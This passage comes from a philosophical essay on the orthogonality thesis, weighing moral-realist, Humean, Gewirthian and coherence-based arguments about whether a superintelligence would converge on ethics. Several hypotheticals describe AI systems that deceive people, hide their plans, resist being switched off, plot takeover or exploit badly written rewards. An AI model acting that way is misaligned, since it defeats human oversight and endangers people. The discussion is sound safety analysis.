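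The post also supports the later premises. People often fail to do what they know they should, but a fully rational AI wouldn't have weakness of will. Bentham's Bulldog also answers the objection that clever psychopaths show intelligence doesn't make anyone moral, replying that no clever person is indifferent to their own suffering. Intelligence might therefore at least lead an agent to value its own pleasure, and the agent might then see that the distinction between itself and others is arbitrary.

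The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, because mistakes in arithmetic make plans fail. A machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would add two crates of steel to two others, plan to use five, and run short. A machine that wrongly believed paperclips to be the most valuable things in the universe would still predict its factory's output correctly, and it would make no fewer paperclips if it never corrected that belief. Arbital similarly argues that an agent that knows which policies lead to many paperclips can do science as well as one that knows which policies lead to many happy beings, but that an agent with false beliefs about arithmetic cannot.

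A superintelligence might still reach moral truth by reasoning alone. A commenter under the post doubted this, comparing moral assumptions to Euclid's parallel postulate. For centuries it seemed obvious that two lines parallel to a third are parallel to each other, until mathematicians found consistent geometries in which this is false. An intelligent being that started from unfamiliar moral axioms might likewise develop a consistent system that humans would find appalling. A realist can answer that only one of the systems is true. But if the false ones are equally consistent, an agent can't identify the true one just by checking for contradictions.

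The comparison with mathematics is a bigger problem for the claim that moral knowledge motivates. Learning that there are infinitely many prime numbers doesn't make anyone want prime numbers. The more moral facts resemble mathematical ones, the easier it is to believe that an AI would learn them, but the harder it is to see why learning them would change what it wants. Bentham's Bulldog writes that an AI wouldn't be an egoist, just as it wouldn't smoke, because both are irrational. But smoking is irrational for people who want to stay healthy, and an agent without that desire would have no reason to stop.

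Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance. If the thesis is true whenever realism is false, these figures imply that realism, if true, has about a 59% chance of refuting the thesis (0.50 ÷ 0.85). Even this critic must therefore think it quite likely that moral facts exist and that some superintelligence could ignore them. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that nothing matters if realism is false, and that this may be a reason to set that possibility aside. He gives this argument a 50% chance of working and so raises the chance of realism to 92.5%. This is a mistake, because although a person may have reason to act as though realism were true, that doesn't make it more likely to be true or affect what a machine would do.

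The post grants that people can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but it also asks whether an agent that people actually designed would come to see that some things aren't worth doing. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it possible, but far from trivially true, that an AI could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal. That is a reasonable doubt about how AIs are likely to turn out, but the thesis requires only that such an AI be possible.

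### Can a belief move an agent by itself?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. A person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent that learned that killing is wrong would stop killing only if it already wanted to avoid doing wrong, or wanted something else that killing would prevent. The third premise would then be false.

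Bostrom notes that the Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't rely on that theory. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any desire its beliefs produced. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) gives the biological example that nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, because the hindbrain takes over. If an AI's desire to make paperclips were as insistent as a person's urge to breathe, the AI could be sincerely moved by moral argument and still make paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog objects that someone with an overwhelming urge to make paperclips would realise, on experiencing pleasure, that pleasure was more worth pursuing. That may be true, but many smokers realise that they should stop and still keep smoking.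 Bentham's Bulldog needs to show that the realisation would weaken the urge in every possible agent.

A highly intelligent agent might also lack the moral beliefs that would motivate it. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, raises the natural worry that an agent's beliefs should become truer as it gets better at choosing means to its ends. They probably would where the truth affected its plans. But no agent can investigate everything, and a paperclip maximiser has little reason to investigate what is truly good, as opposed to what people think is good.

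Or a machine might be so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire. For example, a program might list possible plans, predict how many paperclips each would yield, and carry out the one with the highest number. A theory about how beliefs motivate people might not apply to it. Bostrom adds the condition that designers could give such a system any final goal. That condition nearly assumes the orthogonality thesis, so this defence is less independent than the other two.

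### What moral internalists claim

If true, what Arbital calls universalist moral internalism would undermine the thesis most. It holds that whatever is right must, by definition, motivate every mind that understands it. Arbital contrasts this with what modern internalists usually seem to mean, which is that a person who calls something right is claiming, among other things, that it motivates *her*. This usual view is about the speaker, so a paperclip maximiser that never sincerely calls anything right doesn't contradict it.

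According to a strong form of internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Many philosophers accept only a conditional version, which applies only to people who are psychologically normal, practically rational, or something similar. Many also think other motives can override the moral one. A superintelligence might fail the condition or have stronger motives, so these weaker views are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Dung therefore grants the strong version for the sake of argument and asks whether it undermines the thesis.

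He thinks it doesn't, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, who understand ethics very well in theory but don't care about it at all, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist, but they say the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung says "is not comforting."

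The convergence argument says that a superintelligence would "learn" moral facts, but it appears to work only when "learn" changes meaning partway through. If learning moral facts means being able to state them, explain them and predict what good people will do, intelligence may well be enough, but no one has shown that a motive follows. Learning could instead be defined to include caring about moral facts. The motive would then follow at once, but the definition can't produce it, just as defining sunburn as a burn caused by the sun doesn't make anyone's skin burn. No one has shown that intelligence is enough for learning in this second sense.

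A universalist can avoid this trick by making the substantive claim that anything able to understand ethics in the ordinary sense would start to care about it. The universalist would then have trouble explaining a working paperclip maximiser. Arbital lists six possible responses, which differ in what they imply about the machine's behaviour.

| What the universalist could say | Could the machine still turn a planet into paperclips? |
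|---|---|
| The case for its being possible contains a hidden flaw | No, because it couldn't exist as described |
| It isn't really intelligent | Yes |
| It doesn't truly understand what is right | Yes |
| It isn't an intact mind, and this makes it less capable | Perhaps, but less well than an intact mind could |
| Nothing is right or wrong | Yes |
| Understanding what is right doesn't motivate every mind | Yes |

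If a machine can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy), as in Arbital's example, denying that it is intelligent is mostly a choice of words. Denying that it understands ethics is similar if it can predict everything people will say on the subject. Concluding that nothing is right or wrong is an overreaction. The nihilist reasons that a true moral argument must convince everyone, and that no argument convinces the maximiser. But the maximiser doesn't hold its own goal to that standard, so its indifference hardly supports the standard. Only the claims that the machine has a hidden flaw or a real handicap would, if true, make it less dangerous, and both need evidence about how minds work.

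### Gewirth's argument from agency

In 1978 the philosopher Alan Gewirth offered an argument that, if it works, needs no moral desire to get started. He claimed that any agent that acts for purposes must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, or else contradict itself. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed this as a limit on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the general abilities of a human. An AGI would act for purposes and reason about what it does, so the argument should apply to it. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

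1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I consider that purpose good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every other agent that acts for purposes has the same right.

A paperclip maximiser could accept the first four steps. It values paperclips, and it can't make them if somebody switches it off or takes its hardware. The argument becomes moral when the agent infers that it has a right to what it needs. A chess player needs her queen to win, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to spare it. She expects him to attack it, and defends it. The maximiser could treat people who want to switch it off the same way. According to Kornai, Gewirth took particular care to answer people who deny that there are any rights or duties at all.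 But to bind the maximiser, that answer would have to show that an agent can't plan without claiming rights, and a planner that only works out which actions yield the most paperclips doesn't seem to need to claim any.

The step from one's own right to everyone's appeals to consistency. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) uses a similar idea. If certain reasons justify my action, they must justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply, and I must be able to suppose consistently that everyone with those reasons acts on them. This seriously constrains someone who lies to get a loan, since lenders would stop believing borrowers if everyone in need of money lied. But it only weakly constrains a maximiser whose reason for acting is that the action yields more paperclips, because everyone acting on that reason would further its goal.

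Kornai wanted logicians to turn Gewirth's argument into a proof that a computer could check, and said that an error-free version would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for AGIs capable of understanding it. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated the argument into a formal language that covers necessity, obligation and words such as "I", and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. They found it logically valid after minor repairs. Kornai and colleagues count this as the formalisation Kornai had called for.

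Validity means only that the conclusion follows from the premises. "All paperclip maximisers are kind, and this is a paperclip maximiser, so it is kind" is valid too. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory, and they hold that its steps are necessary because of what notions such as agency, obligation and rights mean. A computer can check what follows from those meanings, but not whether an agent that needs its hardware must think in terms of rights.

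Even a sound proof of Gewirth's principle might not control what an AI does. Kornai compares the principle to mathematical theorems, which bind every agent, however intelligent. For example, nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. But that theorem limits what an agent can do whether or not the agent believes it, while Gewirth's principle concerns what an agent must accept to be consistent, and an inconsistent agent can still hurt people. Kornai recognises this problem, calling the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and observing that people overrule their own better judgement whenever they eat cheesecake.

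He also worries that an AGI might not recognise humans as agents whose rights count, much as few people have qualms about poisoning termites. He adds that a loose coalition of AIs might deny that there is any single "I" for the argument to address. In his 2025 slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai suggests that an AI submits to Gewirth's principle by declaring that it can set its own goals. That makes it easy to tell which AIs the principle covers, but a paperclip maximiser needn't declare this.

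Kornai and his co-authors were more candid in 2023 about the gap between proving a moral principle and acting on it. They imagine an AI with two parts, a theorem prover that can derive Gewirth's principle and a system that pursues whatever the AI finds rewarding. They ask which should control the other, call this "Hume's problem", and don't claim to have solved it. They plan to try different designs in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems. If the theorem prover were in charge, the AI might behave morally because of what it had proved. But somebody would have to put it in charge, and the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect that designers have this choice.

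### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for ethical superintelligence without assuming that moral facts motivate anyone. He starts by pointing out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague for a superintelligence to act on. It doesn't specify how small a clip can be, or whether to count staples, clips inside a computer simulation, or clips that nobody is left to use. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

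It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it used some standard to correct the goal, that standard would seem to be its real final goal, as in Häggström's reply to Lindenfors. Without a standard, the change would be arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and his *Machines learning values* (2020) still lists it among the philosophical problems of teaching values to machines. He answers that the standard could be coherence, the requirement that an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. For instance, a goal that both demands and forbids clips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the agent must revise it. In Petersen's view, coherence is definite enough to guide the revision but too formal to be a goal itself.

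Petersen thinks coherence rules out more than outright contradictions. He discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, a more detailed version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems to change her goals twice a week, although agents normally have reason to protect the goals they have. But this doesn't cast doubt on every strange goal, because a paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day and has no such conflict with its future self.

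Coherence alone doesn't make an agent kind, either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen adds an argument about identity. Because software can copy, split and merge, an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor working towards the same end. It would also see that its designers had built it to serve their ends, much as it builds successors to serve its own. A paperclip maker, for example, would learn to make useful clips because its designers wanted clips that hold paper together. And because there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, the AI would eventually look for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals. Petersen thinks that this search plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

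The argument from copies doesn't show that a superintelligence would care about its designer's intentions. If a paperclip maximiser makes two copies of itself, it has no reason to care which of the three is "really" itself, because all of them want paperclips. It cooperates with the copies because they share its goal. The designer doesn't share that goal, at least once the maximiser has settled on something other than what she intended. Her wish for useful clips is then a fact about the maximiser's history, and the maximiser will give it weight only if its way of working out its goal already treats her intentions as relevant. Petersen's best reply is that an AI that is still learning has no settled goal to set against hers. That may be true of an AI built to learn from its designer's intentions, but a designer could build one that learns from something else.

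Petersen allows for an important exception. Perhaps somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and making as many of these as possible could be a sufficient goal for a superintelligence. In that case, he writes, nothing he has said rules out serious trouble for people. One such agent would be enough to make the orthogonality thesis true for that goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because his argument depends on many claims all being true. He lists five that he thinks Bostrom already accepts, and adds one of his own. If six independent claims each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 30%.

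### How many goals would moral truth rule out?

If moral truths motivated any agent that understood them, the thesis would have far more serious exceptions than the odd goals that mention the agent's own intelligence. A superintelligence might be unable to have any goal that would lead it to do people great harm. To turn the world into paperclips, for example, an AI would have to predict how people would try to stop it. Human behaviour depends partly on morality, so predicting it well might require understanding moral truths. If so, an AI able to turn the world into paperclips would understand those truths and therefore not want to do it.

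This argument has gaps even if we accept its premises. An AI might not need to predict people if they noticed its plan too late to stop it, or if the AI was so powerful that nothing they did could affect the outcome. Many of the worst scenarios are like this. An AI that first had to gain power by persuading or deceiving people would find it harder to avoid learning about them.

But to predict people, an AI needs to know what they *believe* is right. A cook who wants to know which dishes a devout guest will refuse must learn the rules of the guest's religion, but needn't decide whether the religion is true. If two societies disagree about whether a practice is wrong, at most one is correct, yet the AI must model both equally well to predict them. Knowing the moral truth might help a little if people tend to discover it over time. But the AI can treat that tendency as another fact about people,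 and it doesn't follow that the AI will be motivated to act on the truth.

Even if a superintelligence converged on the moral truth and had no immoral goals, it might still be dangerous, because some goals that are terrible for humans might not be immoral. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, then people should die, and suggests that a universe filled with an AI's own pleasure would plausibly be fine. Kornai can imagine AGIs that think it best, on moral grounds, to wipe out all of humanity except one family and start again, though he hopes Gewirth's principle would forbid this. Kornai and colleagues add that humans' horror of murder reflects the fact that people die only once and can't be restored from a copy, so a morality suited to beings that can restart might treat killing differently.

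### Could a machine lack the faculty that grasps moral facts?

Bostrom has a further reply to the view that moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full understanding requires. The strength of this reply depends on the faculty. If nobody can understand why pain is bad without having felt it, a designer could leave out the capacity to feel pain. The AI would know which injuries make people scream and how to prevent or cause them, but it would lack the experience that supposedly creates the motive. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that such an AI might try to acquire consciousness after hearing how good it is, but a paperclip maximiser would do so only if it expected this to produce more paperclips.

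The reply is much weaker if the faculty is ordinary reasoning. An AI needs to follow arguments, notice inconsistencies and generalise from cases in order to design factories. If those abilities are also enough to discover moral truths, nobody can remove its ability to discover them without making it worse at designing factories. The AI might still never apply those abilities to ethics, just as a good mathematician never works on most theorems. But an AI that studied moral philosophy to deceive people, as in Aaronson's example, would have every opportunity to discover moral truths. A defender of the thesis is safer conceding that such an AI could learn what is right, but denying that this would have to change what it does.

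The dispute is then about whether reasoning well includes being moved by one's conclusions. Suppose one part of an AI is an excellent moral reasoner, and another part chooses whichever plan leads to the most paperclips. The reasoner reports that a plan is wrong. The planner uses the report to predict that people will object, and hides the plan from them. This would be impossible only if the planner couldn't read the reasoner's conclusions without caring about them. It wouldn't be enough for the reasoner to care. But if the reasoner did care, it might lie to the planner or try to stop it, and the AI would have to spend effort controlling part of its own mind. A machine that wanted what was right would have no such conflict, so the paperclip maximiser would be less efficient, which would contradict the strong form of the thesis.

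The philosopher Peter Railton, in a passage that Dung quotes, suggests how a handicap of this kind might arise. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common basis, so designers couldn't easily remove the second ability "without serious impairment" of general problem-solving. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. Dung answers that moral ability isn't the same as moral motivation, since an AI could be the world's best at saying what it ought to do and have no wish to do it. That answer is enough if Railton's "responsiveness" means recognising what matters, but it is less convincing if the word means being moved by what matters, because his claim would then be about goals as well as abilities.

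Evidence from psychopaths can't settle this for machines. Psychopaths have human brains, in which evolution and upbringing shaped feeling and learning together, and an AI's designer might be able to separate the two. Dung allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans. He also leaves open whether an AI could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems regardless of what its training rewarded. If an AI could learn that much only with certain goals, that would count against the orthogonality thesis even if moral facts never motivated anyone.

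## Does real intelligence include questioning one's own goals?

Even someone who doubts that moral facts could motivate a machine may think that a mind devoted to paperclips can't be very intelligent, because an intelligent mind would ask whether paperclips are worth making. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon base an objection on this thought in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept the orthogonality thesis for one meaning of "intelligence", but they think the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity requires a different one.

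### One word, two meanings

They reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. Müller and Cannon base this reading on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense of the word. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ. The argument "banks lend money, and every river has banks, so every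 river has something that lends money" fails in the same way.

A defender might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to an end. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for part of a superintelligence's mind. Even if that part is compatible with any goal, another part might not be.

To repair the argument, a defender must use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose that meaning is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to want only paperclips could come to see this as a waste of a life. A being far more intelligent than humans should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that it could have just any goal.

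Suppose instead that both premises concern instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the game. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it infers that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help it win. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. Unlike a foot soldier carrying out orders, a general has to keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

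Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to see what is relevant beyond its immediate task would also see that reflecting on its goals is relevant. They imagine a superintelligent Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon write that the line between these two kinds of conclusion "seems to be arbitrary."

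But a fact is always relevant *to* something. Suppose the program has a 60% chance of winning and a bribe would raise this to 99%. A search for ways to win will find the bribe. Bribery is dishonourable, but that doesn't change the 99% unless it leads somebody to refuse the money or punish the program. A search for ways to win can therefore consider anything beyond the board without treating honour as a reason in itself.

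Their own examples fit this account. The general who retreats still wants to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because she cares more that they both enjoy the game. Neither has changed what they ultimately want. A better example for their purpose would be a general who decides that the war is unjust and goes home. Some people do this, but others have understood the wider battlefield just as well and fought for terrible causes to the end.

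### Häggström's reply

Häggström denies that there are two kinds of intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve one goal or another. He thinks it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

His challenge is hard to meet only because almost any ability could serve some goal. Ethical reflection, for instance, serves the goal of living well. Müller and Cannon could accept this, add that a superintelligence would be very good at ethical reflection, and ask again why its old goal would survive. The important issue is whether using the ability would change the agent's final goal, whatever the ability is called.

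Müller and Cannon list four ways an AI might keep acting on a bad goal: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, never reflect on them despite being able to, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the change. Häggström responds that a superintelligence could reflect, because by definition it can do whatever humans can. He also thinks it would act on any revised goal, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect is an open question and may depend on its design. His argument depends on the claim that it would rarely revise its goal when it did reflect.

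To support this claim, he applies the argument for goal preservation to an agent that is reflecting on its goals. If a paperclip maximiser asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a criterion for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in calling some thoughts "accessible" to an AI. A thought is weakly accessible if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider everything on the list for the Go program. But intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions, so a more intelligent agent is less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false for the Go program. For the program, "negative utility" means fewer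 wins, so if the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility.

That reply assumes that the program's goal determines what the words mean. But a program that understood English would know that people who call it better to keep a promise aren't talking about Go. Häggström has a better answer for this case. If the sentence means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program can recognize that it is true and still carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

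Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that humans revise their goals. Häggström suggests that this may be a symptom of confusion, since people who don't know what they ultimately want try several goals until one seems to fit. He thinks the human most like the maximiser in steadfastness is a heroin addict who robs his poor mother to buy the drug. Dung proposes that if people's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, then people don't revise their final goals either. On that definition, "final goal" covers much less than it usually does. A banker who retrains as a nurse seems to have changed something important about what she wants, even though her basic drives are the same.

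Defenders of the thesis can accept, however, that humans reflect on their goals and revise them. The thesis requires only that another kind of intelligent mind could exist that doesn't revise its goals.

Häggström concedes the circularity in his answer to Lindenfors, and he also grants that most of his reasoning would fail if the argument from moral facts were sound. He calls the combination of claims that argument needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but can't rule it out, so he gives it some probability and concludes that it reduces the chance of a catastrophe but doesn't eliminate it. For example, suppose someone would put the risk at 20% if the Tall Order were false. If they give it a 25% chance of being true, and think its truth would remove the risk entirely, they should put the overall risk at 15%. This is a sensible way to decide how much to worry, but it doesn't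 defend the thesis that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, because it supports only the weaker claim that one might be possible.

### What it takes to reject a goal

An agent that rejects its final goal after reflection must be able to think about the goal, have a reason to reject it, and have some other standard to judge it by. Müller and Cannon argue mainly that a superintelligence could think about its goals, which is the easiest of the three requirements to grant. They note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, so an idealised agent can be superb at getting reward without being able to change its goal. But AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world. A machine that could study its own code would almost certainly be able to think about the goals that code makes it pursue.

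An agent might also have reasons to think about its goal. The goal might be vague, or another agent might offer it something in return for changing the goal, as in the cases Miller and colleagues describe. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make 1,000 paperclips in the hour it would spend reflecting, and reflection has a 1% chance of revealing an ambiguity that would otherwise waste a million paperclips. The expected saving is 10,000 paperclips, so the maximiser reflects. But it is trying to find out more exactly what counts as a paperclip, and it has no reason yet to doubt that paperclips are worth making.

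An AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips would need some other standard to doubt that making them is worthwhile. People usually have other standards because they want many things, and Müller and Cannon say that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with others. A woman who wants to be rich and also wants to see her children grow up can judge each wish by the other. An agent with only one final goal can't do this. An AI with several final goals could, but it would give up a goal only for the sake of something else it already wanted.

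Moral facts, or the coherence that Petersen relies on, might supply a standard that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Müller and Cannon don't propose another such standard, but they quote the philosopher Olav Vassend's remark that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function instead of its probabilities. That is true, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to revise its goal or determine which goal it should adopt.

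They think a defender of the thesis could escape by embracing relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, but couldn't then discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical that there are objective moral truths, yet he argues about ethics almost every day. The defender doesn't need any view about relativism, because a paperclip maximiser could completely understand an excellent standard for judging goals and still not use it.

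Müller and Cannon also consider this possibility, describing an AI that sees that its goal is wrong but lacks the motivation to change it. They object that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis, and that an AI without motivation might not be dangerous. But this AI lacks only moral motivation, and it still wants paperclips. Assuming that a highly intelligent agent could be like this also doesn't replace the orthogonality thesis, because the assumption is the thesis applied to that goal.

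### Irrational but not unintelligent

Philosophers call a concept of rationality normatively thick if it includes standards for what a person ought to want. A thin concept covers only skill in pursuing whatever the person does want. Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" because some philosophers use "rationality" in the thick sense. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, Armstrong says that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better.

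Others think intelligence can't be thin, at least in living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden".

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a good test of whether someone can be intelligent in the thin sense but not the thick one. Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), called Bostrom's treatment of the case "a dubious definitional game". Danaher suggested that if the man really is irrational, it is because anyone highly skilled at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to their future Tuesday selves. In that case, thin intelligence alone would rule out the indifference.

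That depends on how the man feels when Tuesday comes. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses two versions of the case that Sharon Street had distinguished. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, as Hortense's do, so he spends Tuesday trying to escape the agony he arranged. Danaher has a point about this version, because the man wastes effort working against himself, which a good planner would want to avoid.

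In the other version, the man is just as indifferent when Tuesday comes, and bears the pain with detachment. Street thinks he is not so obviously irrational. Chappell replies that such a man may not really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case he has the ordinary preference to have his pains on days when they don't bother him.

To isolate the strange preference, Chappell has the man choose between two experiences that a machine can give him. One is the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering, and Chappell finds this just as irrational as before.

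The man's preference may well be irrational, but he could predict exactly how each experience would feel and still choose the same way. Better prediction or planning wouldn't change his mind, because any mistake he is making is in what he prefers. He could therefore be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if Parfit is right that he is irrational.

*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a post that argues for a narrower thesis, objects that the man plans well only for certain goals. If he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would do badly, because he would accept 50 units of pain on a Tuesday to avoid one on a Wednesday. According to the post, a person's irrationality therefore limits which goals he can pursue intelligently.

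But the post's claim is true of a different man, one who wants to avoid all pain but keeps forgetting Tuesdays when he plans. That man is a poor planner and so less intelligent even in the thin sense. Parfit's man doesn't forget Tuesdays. He doesn't care about avoiding pain on future Tuesdays, so his plan saves him one unit of pain and gives up nothing he cares about.

### Would a perfect reasoner examine its desires?

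Bostrom remarks in passing that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational, even instrumentally, in every domain. Critics can reply that the thesis is supposed to cover more or less any level of intelligence, including that of an agent that reasons perfectly in every domain. Such an agent would also reason about its own desires, since they are one of those domains. A defender who exempts desires seems to define intelligence as whatever produces beliefs but not desires, which assumes the separation that the thesis asserts.

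In a more detailed version of this objection, an AI that wants to achieve its goal has reason to inspect its own hardware and code, since its less capable makers probably left mistakes in them. While doing so, it finds the lines that represent its goal. If someone held up a sign saying that the AI's real goal was to switch itself off, the AI would see the sign as a description of a goal and ask whether it was correct. It could ask the same about the lines in its code. Facts about the code can't settle what the AI ought to want, so it would have to decide for itself. It might conclude that its true goal was to find out what its makers had intended.

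The comparison with the sign is misleading because the sign only describes a goal, while the code makes the AI act as it does. A faulty program for adding up invoices doesn't correct itself just because its author wanted a different total. Somebody could write a program that inspects its own code and rewrites it to match the author's intentions, and that might be a very good idea, but the program would still be following the instructions it started with. The thesis requires only that a different program could exist, one that works out exactly what its makers meant and still goes on making paperclips.

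The objection does show that a definition can't establish the thesis. Even if Bostrom defines "intelligence" as only instrumental reasoning, it is still an open question whether an agent could be superb at such reasoning and never use it to question its own goal. Answering that question requires either an argument about how such an agent would choose, like Häggström's, or a design for such an agent.

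The objection also doesn't rule out danger from AI. An AI might be too limited to examine its goal but powerful enough to do great damage, or its makers might have given it the goal of avoiding introspection. And even if it did reject its goal, it might not choose a kinder one.

### Does it matter what we call it?

A practical reply is that an agent able to reshape the world is dangerous whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent. Müller and Cannon largely concede this, warning that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. But they deny that it would be superintelligent, and they think controlling it would be a very different problem. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than people in a few strategically important domains.

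The reply works against anyone who objects only to the word "intelligent", since people would still have to stop a paperclip maximiser even if philosophers agreed to call it unintelligent.

If no system could become able to reshape the world without also coming to question its goals, the dangerous, unquestioning system wouldn't exist, whatever we called it. To take over, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have to obtain money, design machines, predict what its opponents would do and notice that people could switch it off. It could learn to do each of these by asking what would lead to more paperclips. To support the claim, Müller and Cannon would have to identify an ability that an AI needs in order to take over and could acquire only by becoming willing to give up its goal. Widening the frame isn't such an ability, because the Go program in their own example widens it far enough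 to think of killing everyone while still wanting only to win at Go.

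## What do reinforcement learning and trained AI models show?

Developers train capable AI systems and choose what to train them for, so we can check whether ability depends on that choice. The simplest case is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-reward actions more likely. A programmer writes the reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into rewards, separately from the learning algorithm.

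Imagine a machine with one lever that makes a paperclip and another that makes a postage stamp. For each lever it stores an estimate of the reward, starting at zero. After each pull it moves that lever's estimate halfway towards the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

If a paperclip earns a reward of 1 and a stamp earns 0, the estimate for the paperclip lever rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the machine soon pulls that lever almost every time. To get a machine that makes stamps, the programmer swaps the two rewards. The rest of the program stays the same and learns just as fast. Larger systems also factor in predicted future rewards, but the reward is still a number that comes from outside the algorithm.

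Developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising more or less any reward function, which Dung regards as an analogue of the orthogonality thesis. He points to video-game programs that competently exploit badly written reward functions, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. Such a program is very good at something pointless, but it is good at only one thing, and the thesis is about agents with broad intelligence.

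### Is the reward the goal?

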